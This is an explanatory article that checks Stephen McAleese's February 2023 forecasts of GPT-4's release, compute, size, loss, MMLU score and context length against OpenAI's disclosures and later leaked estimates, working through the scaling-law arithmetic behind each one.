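# Stephen McAleese's 2023 predictions about GPT-4 and how they turned out

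## What did McAleese predict about GPT-4?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, following GPT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). In late 2022, OpenAI had also released ChatGPT, a conversational program built on an improved GPT-3.5. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network that all these models use.

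On 17 February 2023, twenty-five days before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese, a software engineer interested in AI safety, posted *GPT-4 Predictions* (the February post) on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic. McAleese wanted some idea of when GPT-4 would arrive and what it would be able to do, and thought it would be interesting to check the guesses afterwards. A Twitter thread by Matthew Barnett partly inspired the post. On 17 March, three days after the release, McAleese graded the guesses in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (the March post). McAleese edited both posts after publication.

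### The terms, with GPT-3 as the example

A language model has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). McAleese took GPT-3's figure of 3.14e23 FLOP (3.14 × 10²³) from the research group Epoch AI.

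McAleese expected GPT-4 to have a loss of 1.87 and put GPT-3's at 2.00. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% would have a loss of 2.00, and raising that probability to about 15.4% would lower the loss to 1.87 (arithmetic done for this reference). Small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do.

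The 2.00 is an estimate from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens or compute. Researchers train a range of models, record their losses, fit a curve and extend it to models that nobody has built yet. McAleese used the formula in a 2022 paper by the AI company DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla formula after a 70-billion-parameter model in the same paper. With such a formula, an outsider can estimate a future model's loss by guessing its size and the amount of training data.

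It is hard to judge a model's abilities from its loss alone, so McAleese converted the loss into a score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25%. In the figures McAleese collected, an average human rater scored 34.5%, GPT-3 43.9% and an average human expert 89.8%. A fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM had the highest score of any model as of February 2023, at 75.2%.

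The predictions also involve context length, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. This limits the length of the documents and conversations it can handle. GPT-2 could handle 1,024 tokens and the original GPT-3 could handle 2,048. OpenAI had since raised the limit to 4,096 for newer models such as ChatGPT.

### The predictions

McAleese drew on a few outside sources for what he couldn't calculate with a formula. He used Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, for timing. His predictions about the model's general character drew on answers about GPT-4 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given at an online meetup. The chips in the table are A100s, the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that McAleese expected OpenAI to use for most of the training.

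| Subject | Prediction in the February post | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Some time in 2023 | Metaculus: 50% chance by May 2023, about 93% by the end of the year |
| Chips | 2,000 to 15,000 A100 GPUs | McAleese's assumption |
| Training time | 1 to 6 months | McAleese's assumption |
| Training compute | 5.63e24 FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's | Calculated from chips and time |
| Parameters | About 200 billion as best guess; 175 billion for the loss calculation | DeepMind's tables, in line with Altman's remark |
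| Training tokens | 4 trillion, about 13 times GPT-3's | DeepMind's advice for a model of 175 billion parameters |
| Loss | 1.87 | Chinchilla formula |
| MMLU score | 78.9%, a possible new record | Straight line through the loss and score of earlier models |
| Input | Text only | Altman's remark |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | Altman's remark that it would grow; the figure is McAleese's guess |
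| Writing | People may be unable to tell it from human writing | Straight line through results for GPT-3 and smaller models |

Some of these entries differ between the two posts. The predicted MMLU score is 78.9% in the February post as it now stands, but 79.4% in the March post. In February, McAleese gave a best guess of about 200 billion parameters, warned that the data were too variable for a precise estimate, and then assumed 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, when calculating the loss. The March post gives only the 175 billion figure. McAleese also wrote in March that they had expected the release around the middle of the year and had predicted a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. The February post uses "dense" only to describe earlier GPT models, so it at most implied that prediction for GPT-4.

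McAleese based the prediction about writing on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which reported how often people could tell text by models of various sizes from text by humans. The larger the model, the closer people's accuracy came to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. McAleese plotted those results against calculated loss and extended the line to GPT-4, where it fell below 50%. McAleese also suggested that GPT-4 might be the first model to write convincingly human blog posts without a human editor. GPT-3 had not managed that, and people had edited its article before the *Guardian* published it.

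McAleese also expected GPT-4 to be very impressive but probably not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought it could also be "highly capable at programming". Based on the numbers alone, McAleese thought GPT-4 was unlikely to improve on GPT-3 as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. OpenAI had used about 200 times more compute on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, and McAleese expected only about a twentyfold increase for GPT-4. In McAleese's table, loss falls by 0.58 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but by only 0.13 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (differences calculated for this reference).

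McAleese then gave two reasons why the step might still feel just as large. GPT-3 might be just below a threshold in some skill, especially writing, so a small gain would take GPT-4 past it. Or GPT-4 might show emergent capabilities, which are mostly absent from smaller models but appear in larger ones. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, yet it could do some arithmetic, write code and pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. These reservations are sensible, but they make the forecast of a smaller step nearly impossible to grade, because either a modest or a spectacular GPT-4 would have been consistent with it.

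### What McAleese calculated and what they took on trust

McAleese derived the compute, the loss, the test score and the claim about writing from calculations that relied partly on guesswork. The compute figure depends entirely on how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, and McAleese had to assume a range for both. The middle half of McAleese's estimates ran from 3.2e24 to 9.7e24 FLOP, a factor of three, so the three digits of 5.63e24 suggest more precision than the method had. The figure of 4 trillion training tokens depended on OpenAI finding that much text. Still, readers could see each assumption, change it and redo the calculations, as some commenters did.

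McAleese used the Metaculus forecast for the release date because Altman had not given a date. In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman whether GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter or the first half of the year. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he replied that it would come out when OpenAI was confident of releasing it "safely and responsibly", and that OpenAI would in general hold technology back for much longer than people would like. Altman also called the rumours about GPT-4 ridiculous and predicted that people would be disappointed, because they seemed to expect an actual AGI and OpenAI did not have one. McAleese quoted that last remark to support their own prediction of "probably not an AGI".

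McAleese took the remaining three claims from Altman's answers at the meetup. They were that GPT-4 would be text-only, that it would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute and perform much better, and that it would have a longer context. McAleese gave no date for these remarks. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) announced the session, held for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, for Sunday 5 September 2021, so the remarks were more than seventeen months old when McAleese wrote.

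They had also reached the public through disputed notes of an unrecorded session. A LessWrong user called p.b. took the notes because the first such meetup with Altman had left no record for those who missed it, and posted them on the site. According to p.b.'s account in *Sam Altman Q&A Notes*, other participants disputed whether the notes represented Altman fairly. p.b. clarified some of them and maintained that they were accurate "within the limits of a very short summary", and some other attendees agreed. People also argued over whether the notes should have been published at all. The moderators took them down, and they stayed down after Altman replied that he liked to talk to this community in an "off the record-ish way".

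The Decoder's *OpenAI* is a surviving press account based on the notes, which its writer cautioned were not an official announcement. It matches McAleese's three points but adds "probably" to the one about size. That point mattered more in 2021 than it may seem to now, because the head of the chip company Cerebras had told *WIRED*, citing a conversation with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, some 570 times as many as GPT-3 (arithmetic done for this reference). At the meetup Altman said OpenAI was not aiming for that. The Decoder also reported that Altman expected progress to come mainly from higher-quality data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, a point missing from McAleese's list. McAleese's calculations did not account for better algorithms. When a commenter asked about technical improvements in training, McAleese conceded that the predictions were "probably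 somewhat conservative" for that reason.

The three predictions taken from Altman relied on his remarks to different degrees. The size estimate would have been much the same without them, because DeepMind's tables independently put the best size for a budget of 5.63e24 FLOP between 175 and 280 billion parameters. For context length, Altman indicated only that it would increase, and McAleese doubled the latest figure based on past trends and growing chip memory. Commenters gave reasons to think this was too cautious. One noted that an existing OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, already accepted about 8,000 tokens, and another passed on a Twitter rumour, supposedly from a leaked document, of at least 32,000. McAleese based the text-only prediction solely on Altman's remark and the fact that earlier GPT models were text-only.

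A commenter on the February post singled out this prediction before the release. The commenter objected that Altman's remarks were weak evidence because he had made them "a very long time ago" and OpenAI would have trained the current GPT-4 well afterwards. The commenter added that current reporting strongly suggested a multimodal model, which can handle other kinds of data besides text. Earlier reports had mentioned images, and now Microsoft Germany had said that GPT-4 would come the following week and would handle video.

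Hahn (2023) reported that statement in *GPT-4 is coming next week*, an article for the German technology outlet Heise. At a company event on 9 March, Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said almost in passing that "we will introduce GPT-4 next week" and that there would be multimodal models, giving video as an example. Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner, so this was far better evidence than eighteen-month-old notes. The warning must therefore have come in the last few days before 14 March, about three weeks after McAleese posted, so McAleese could not have known of Braun's remark in February. The reports about images were older, though the commenter did not say by how much, and anyone could have checked the date of Altman's remarks. The text-only line is still in the edited post, although GPT-4 accepts images as well as text.

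## How were the compute, size and test score worked out?

McAleese estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time. He then used compute to estimate the model's size and the amount of data, used those to estimate the loss, and used the loss to predict the MMLU score. A wrong guess about the chips or training time carries through to the MMLU score, but the error shrinks along the way because loss falls very slowly as compute grows.

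### Compute

To estimate GPT-4's training compute, McAleese multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the training time. They assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for 1 to 6 months, each doing 160 trillion operations per second (160 teraFLOP/s), about half the chip's theoretical peak of 312. The chip count had some public basis, since Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, built exclusively for OpenAI, in May 2020. McAleese also estimated that OpenAI would have needed about 2,000 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, to train GPT-3 in 30 days.

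McAleese handled the ranges with Squiggle, a small programming language for calculating with probability distributions. According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, the word "to" in an expression like "2000 to 15000" creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% confidence interval between the two numbers, rather than making every number in the range equally likely. So McAleese's model gave a 5% chance to fewer than 2,000 chips and another 5% to more than 15,000. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, about 5,480 chips and 2.45 months. These are well below the midpoints of 8,500 chips and 3.5 months.

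The two medians give 5.56e24 FLOP, while the midpoints would have given 1.23e25, more than twice as much (calculated for this reference). McAleese reported a median of 5.63e24. The 1% gap from the exact median is probably sampling noise, since Squiggle's playground draws only 1,000 random samples by default, as *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* explains. The 90% interval runs from about 1.4e24 to 2.1e25, a factor of 15 (calculated for this reference).

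Commenters thought the chip count might be too low. One called it the crux of the compute estimate and said more than 15,000 was possible, though unlikely. Another replied that OpenAI's cluster had grown a lot since 2020. Morgan Stanley was reporting that GPT-5 was being trained on 25,000 GPUs and implying that most of them had already been used for GPT-4, so the commenter took the midpoint of 10,000 and 25,000, which is 17,500.

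McAleese credited the speed of 160 teraFLOP/s to the paper on Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, but that paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), gives only 113 to 126 teraFLOP/s per A100. The figure more likely comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), which reports 163 for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. Using the lower speeds would have reduced the median to between 3.9e24 and 4.4e24 FLOP (calculated for this reference), a small change compared with the uncertainty about the number of chips and months.

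### Size and training data

A common approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the 6 covers a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP for GPT-3 (calculated for this reference), almost exactly the figure McAleese took from Epoch AI.

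With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. OpenAI's researchers favoured size in their 2020 scaling laws, under which a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla formula, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla used over four times as much text and did better on nearly every test. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), whereas GPT-3 was trained on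 fewer than two.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed the compute, varied the size and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. Each method produced a table of the best compute and number of tokens for each model size, and McAleese averaged the three. The averaged table lists 3.22e24 FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 1.90e25 FLOP for 280 billion. The budget of 5.63e24 FLOP lies between them, so he guessed 200 billion parameters.

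The averaged table contained errors, which a commenter found by dividing compute by the product of parameters and tokens. The result should be about 6 in every row, but in three rows it was 0.6, 60 and 2.75. McAleese at first defended the table, saying that its values were empirical and that the 6 was a rule of thumb. The commenter pointed out that two of the discrepancies were exactly a factor of ten, which suggested typing mistakes. McAleese then found that a missing row, for one billion parameters, had shifted the table, and corrected it.

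Neither of them explained the 2.75, which is still in the row for 175 billion parameters. It seems to come from a misprint in DeepMind's appendix. For a model of that size, the third method's table lists 12.0 trillion tokens and 1.26e24 FLOP, but 6ND gives 1.26e25. Correcting that entry raises the average for 175 billion parameters from 3.22e24 to 7.0e24 FLOP. That is more than McAleese's budget, so the averages would have given a model of roughly 157 billion parameters instead of one between 175 and 280 billion. McAleese's guess still looks fairly reasonable, since the first two methods separately give about 211 and 195 billion, though the third gives about 119 billion (all calculated for this reference by interpolating in the tables).

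McAleese calculated the loss using 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend over 4.2 trillion tokens in their text and 3.7 trillion in their main table, so 4 trillion is a fair reading. It was less clear whether that much high-quality text existed. McAleese cited one estimate of about 10 trillion tokens worldwide and another of only 3.2 trillion, and assumed that OpenAI would find enough.

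By 6ND, however, training a model with 175 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 4.2e24 FLOP, three quarters of the 5.63e24 McAleese had just estimated. The full estimate would have been enough for about 5.4 trillion tokens (calculated for this reference). McAleese didn't mention the gap. It closes under the training-time formula from the Megatron-LM paper, which *GPT-4 Predictions* also quotes. That formula counts 8 operations per parameter per token, equivalent to one extra forward pass, and gives 5.6e24 FLOP. The match is probably a coincidence, because McAleese took the token count from DeepMind's paper.

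### Loss

The Chinchilla formula gives the loss L as a sum of three terms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The second is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found the five constants by fitting the formula to their own training runs, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later re-examined the fit. The breakdown below uses McAleese's inputs, but the separate terms were calculated for this reference.

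| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Fixed term | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| GPT-4 (assumed) | 175 billion | 4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.122 | 1.873 |

McAleese gave both models the same size, so the whole predicted improvement comes from the extra text. Choosing 200 billion parameters instead of 175 billion would hardly change the loss, because GPT-4's size term is already small and would fall only to 0.058. Using the remaining quarter of the compute to train on more text would have lowered the loss to 1.863 (calculated for this reference).

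McAleese also applied the formula far outside the range of its data. The largest models DeepMind used to fit it had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used about 500 billion tokens. McAleese's GPT-4 was about 11 times larger and used 8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

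*GPT-4 Predictions* misdescribes scaling laws when introducing them. McAleese wrote that a tenfold increase in compute, data and parameters lowers the loss by one unit and a hundredfold increase lowers it by two. That describes a logarithmic law, but scaling laws are power laws, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the loss, or the part of it above a fixed floor, by the same factor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper McAleese was describing, gives an exponent of about 0.054 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, or 0.23 from a starting loss of 2.00. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, with exponents this small, even large multiples of compute produce only modest reductions in loss. Under McAleese's stated rule, 18 times GPT-3's compute would have lowered the loss from 2.00 to about 0.75, far below the 1.69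 that the Chinchilla formula treats as the minimum (calculated for this reference). The error did not affect the predictions, because McAleese used the correct formula to calculate them.

### The MMLU score

No established formula converted loss into a test score, so McAleese made one from five earlier models. They calculated each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, then used linear regression to fit a line relating loss to published MMLU scores. The last column below, calculated for this reference, shows the MMLU score the line gives for each model.

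| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.873 | (unknown) | 78.9% |

The line rises by about two percentage points for every 0.01 drop in loss. It fits three of the models closely but misses the other two, GPT-3 and Gopher, by about 9 and 6 points. Those two have almost the same calculated loss, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher. McAleese compared Gopher with Chinchilla, whose loss is 3% lower and whose score is 7.6 points higher, and concluded that performance is quite sensitive to loss. Comparing GPT-3 with Gopher suggests that much of the score also depends on things the calculated loss leaves out. All five losses come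 from a formula that uses only the number of parameters and tokens, so two models with the same counts get the same loss even if one was trained on better text.

GPT-J is a questionable point to include. Its score of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it gives little information about how fast scores rise once models do better than chance. It also lies far from the other points, so it strongly affects the slope. Leaving it out raises the prediction to about 83%. The table below shows the effects of this and some other changes, all calculated for this reference. In the last three rows, the model still has 175 billion parameters and uses all its compute on text.

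| Change to McAleese's calculation | Predicted MMLU score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| Leave out GPT-J | 82.9% |
| Leave out GPT-3 | 80.9% |
| Leave out Gopher | 77.4% |
| Leave out Chinchilla | 78.2% |
| Leave out PaLM | 78.3% |
| Use the whole median budget, 5.63e24 FLOP | 80.9% |
| Use the lower-quartile budget, 3.2e24 FLOP | 77.0% |
| Use the upper-quartile budget, 9.7e24 FLOP | 84.1% |

A threefold range in compute changes the predicted score by only seven percentage points, so the guesses about chips and months matter less than the uncertainty in the fitted line. The line rests on five data points, which are scattered enough that a standard 95% prediction interval extends about 26 percentage points either way, from 53% to beyond 100% (calculated for this reference). The statistics alone supported little more than the prediction that GPT-4 would probably beat GPT-3.

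A straight line also has no upper limit. This one reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77 and would give a perfect model 116% (calculated for this reference). Real scores must level off before that, but the five data points don't show where. One commenter's equation for the same plot reaches 100% sooner, at a loss of 1.83, and gives GPT-4 about 89.5%. It overestimates the scores of both Chinchilla and PaLM in the current table by about seven percentage points, so it may describe an earlier version of the data.

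### Human-like writing and context length

McAleese fitted the line for human-like writing similarly, but assumed 300 billion training tokens for every model in the GPT-3 paper's graph. The line falls below 50% for GPT-4, but people's accuracy at spotting its text would more plausibly level off at 50%, which is what they would get by guessing. McAleese claimed only that the text "could be indistinguishable" from human writing.

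This line goes further beyond the evidence than the MMLU one does. The models on it were all trained on 300 billion tokens and differ only in size. Even an infinitely large model trained on that many tokens would have a loss of 1.94 (calculated for this reference), so no model in that series could reach GPT-4's 1.87. McAleese was therefore assuming that a reduction in loss from more text would make writing as convincing as an equal reduction from more parameters, and the graph had no evidence on that.

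McAleese predicted GPT-4's context length by doubling OpenAI's existing limit, which had already doubled twice since GPT-2, rather than by fitting a line. There was a technical reason to expect modest increases, because a standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the compute and memory needed for those comparisons. GPT-3 already reduced this in some of its layers by comparing each token only with its neighbours.

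## What did OpenAI withhold, and were the estimates of size and compute too low?

McAleese's estimate of GPT-4's training compute was probably about four times too low, and the estimate of its total size was probably about ten times too low. Both comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI withheld the actual numbers, leaving only leaks and outside estimates. OpenAI did publish enough to settle the predictions about the release date, inputs and context length.

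### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer that takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer. The report also lists many exam and benchmark scores.

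OpenAI had published the number of parameters and training tokens for GPT-3. In the GPT-4 report, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" and gave no further details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report therefore omitted almost everything McAleese had calculated except the MMLU score. Its graphs of performance against compute set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they show what fraction of that compute OpenAI's test models used, but not the absolute amount for any model.

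OpenAI disclosed a few more facts in other documents. Its launch post gave the context length as 8,192 tokens and offered limited access to a second version with 32,768. The post also mentioned a supercomputer that OpenAI had designed with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, but not how many chips the machine had. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. So when McAleese made his predictions in February 2023, OpenAI had already been testing and adjusting the model for about six months.

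OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. More than a year later, it still hadn't made any of the main numbers public. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index (May 2024), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave GPT-4 zero for data size, compute, development time and amount of hardware. OpenAI could have earned each point by disclosing a figure rounded to one significant digit.

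In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, written for the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) argued that OpenAI was keeping the design secret because competitors could copy it, not for safety. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to have equally capable models soon. That prediction held up fairly well. A year later, SemiAnalysis described every model released since as roughly at GPT-4's level. But this doesn't show what OpenAI's motives were, and OpenAI had itself named competition as a reason.

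### How McAleese filled the gaps

In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, McAleese estimated the missing numbers from the information available. Commenters had suggested that OpenAI used 15,000 GPUs or more, so McAleese concluded that his compute estimate might be too low by a factor of two. The next paragraph cites Epoch AI's figure of 2.2e25 FLOP and raises that factor to four. McAleese called the Epoch AI figure "the true value", which is too strong for an outsider's estimate. He later edited the post, so the figure may date from after March 2023.

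McAleese reasoned that GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August, so GPT-4 had taken about four to seven months to train. McAleese therefore concluded that the predicted range of one to six months was too low. But the gap between the two dates is the maximum training time only if OpenAI started training GPT-4 after finishing GPT-3.5. Even then, OpenAI could have waited before starting, which would make the training time shorter than the gap.

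To estimate the parameter count, McAleese refitted the data from February to predict loss from MMLU scores rather than the reverse. GPT-4's reported score gave a loss of about 1.85. McAleese combined that with the compute estimate and a range of 1 to 10 trillion training tokens, and used DeepMind's tables to arrive at 300 to 500 billion parameters. The summary table at the end of the March post lists 300 to 1,000 billion instead, with no explanation.

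Both ends of the wider range are easy to reproduce. McAleese's averaged table from February gives almost exactly 300 billion parameters for 2.2e25 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, given the same compute and a loss of 1.85, gives about 1.1 trillion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens (both calculated for this reference). But the tables and the formula describe dense models, and according to the leaks, GPT-4 wasn't dense. At most, they can be used to estimate how large a dense model would need to be to match it.

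### The leaked figures

In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said publicly that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight expert models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming framework PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported both remarks and noted that OpenAI had made no statement.

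Patel and Wong's article followed on 10 July. In the free part, they wrote that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers, but they soon leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder summarised them as about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million.

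An expert is one of several alternative blocks of parameters inside the network. For each token, a small routing component picks only two of the 16. *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, a repost of the figures, also lists about 55 billion parameters that every token uses, which brings the total used per token to about 280 billion. It reports that training took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s and used 2.15e25 FLOP.

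These numbers are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts and the shared part come to 1.83 trillion parameters, and two experts and the shared part come to 277 billion. Putting 277 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens into the 6ND formula gives 2.16e25 FLOP (calculated for this reference). This makes it less likely that someone carelessly made the numbers up, but it doesn't independently confirm them, since the compute could have been calculated from the parameter and token counts.

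Epoch AI's estimate doesn't provide much independent support either. Its list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP now puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 and marks the figure as low-precision. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. The GPT-4 entry in Epoch AI's dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s, the same number as in the leak, and gives a 90% interval from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. It describes the figure of 13 trillion tokens as reported by sources such as SemiAnalysis and "not verified by OpenAI".

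The AI company Inflection provides one weak check on these estimates. It reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 1e25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5e25 FLOP or more (calculated for this reference). That is within Epoch AI's interval, but its reliability depends on how Inflection knew or estimated GPT-4's compute. SemiAnalysis, The Decoder and Epoch AI do not report that OpenAI confirmed any of these numbers.

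### The grades

The table compares the predictions in *GPT-4 Predictions* with the best figures now available. OpenAI published the figures for release, input and context length. The others are leaks or estimates. The ratios were calculated for this report.

| Subject | Prediction | Later figure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Some time in 2023 | 14 March 2023 | Right, though earlier than McAleese expected |
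| Input | Text only | Text and images | Wrong |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 and 32,768 tokens | Half right |
| Training compute | 5.63e24 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP | About 4 times too low |
| Chips | 2,000 to 15,000 A100s | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | Too low |
| Training time | 1 to 6 months | 90 to 100 days | Right |
| Parameters, total | 175 to 200 billion | 1.8 trillion | About 10 times too low |
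| Parameters used per token | 175 to 200 billion | 280 billion | About 1.5 times too low |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 13 trillion, including repeats | About 3 times too low |

### Why the compute estimate was too low

The number of GPUs accounts for the whole error in compute. The next table splits the error into GPU count, speed per GPU and training time, using the medians of McAleese's Squiggle model and a training time of 95 days, the middle of the reported range. It has two columns of later figures because SemiAnalysis has given two GPU counts. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) kept the compute at 2.15e25 FLOP and the time at 90 to 100 days, but lowered the number of A100s from 25,000 to about 20,000. The speeds implied by each count, and the ratios, were calculated for this reference.

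| Factor | McAleese's median | If 25,000 GPUs | If 20,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of A100s | 5,480 | 4.6 times as many | 3.7 times as many |
| Training time | 73 days | 1.3 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| Speed per GPU | 160 teraFLOP/s | 105 teraFLOP/s (0.65 times) | 131 teraFLOP/s (0.82 times) |
| Training compute | 5.56e24 FLOP | 3.9 times as much | 3.9 times as much |

McAleese overestimated the speed of each chip, which partly offset his error in the number of chips. He put it at about half the theoretical peak, but the leaked figures imply 34% with 25,000 GPUs, or 42% with 20,000. Both are normal for large training runs, which typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI.

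With 25,000 GPUs and no other changes, McAleese's model would have given 2.5e24 × 10, or 2.5e25 FLOP, slightly more than the leaked figure. The 17,500 GPUs that the commenter suggested before the release would have given 1.8e25 FLOP, well within Epoch AI's interval (both calculated for this reference). The median of McAleese's range was little more than half the 10,000 GPUs in Microsoft's 2020 machine for OpenAI, and it did not account for two years of growth.

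McAleese's compute forecast was poor, but its stated range makes it better than the factor of four suggests. Both 2.1e25 and 2.15e25 FLOP lie near the 95th percentile of the forecast distribution, so a result that high or higher had roughly a 5% chance under McAleese's model. The GPU forecast was worse, because 25,000 or more GPUs had less than a 1% chance under the model. These percentiles were calculated for this reference.

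If the second-hand reports are wrong, the size of McAleese's error could be quite different. His median would be 1.5 times too low at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and 7.8 times too low at the top (calculated for this reference), so it is still fairly safe to call the estimate too low.

McAleese judged the training-time prediction too harshly. The reported 90 to 100 days is about three months, which is well within the predicted range and below the four to seven months that McAleese inferred in March. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses the same figure but takes it from Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a second source.

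The error also matters for McAleese's argument that GPT-4 would probably be a smaller step than GPT-3. At 2.1e25 FLOP, compute increased about 67-fold (calculated for this reference) rather than 20-fold. That is still smaller than the 200-fold increase of the previous step, but much closer to it.

### Size and training data

Whether the size estimate was badly wrong depends on which parameters are counted. McAleese assumed that GPT-4 would be the same size as GPT-3. According to the leak, it has ten times as many parameters in total, but most are idle for any given token, and the number in use is only 1.6 times GPT-3's. The compute needed for each token depends on the parameters in use, so the smaller ratio is the fairer test of McAleese's calculation. The larger ratio is the fairer test of what McAleese wrote, since they gave a total and didn't consider a mixture of experts.

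McAleese's method would have come close to the leaked figures if he had used a better compute estimate. One row of the averaged table in *GPT-4 Predictions* has 280 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens and 1.9e25 FLOP. The leaked figures are 280 billion parameters used per token, 13 trillion tokens and 2.15e25 FLOP. Some of this match is luck, because DeepMind fitted its scaling laws to dense models and the table averages three methods that disagree. Still, it suggests that most of the error in his estimates of parameters per token and training data came from the GPU count, not the scaling laws.

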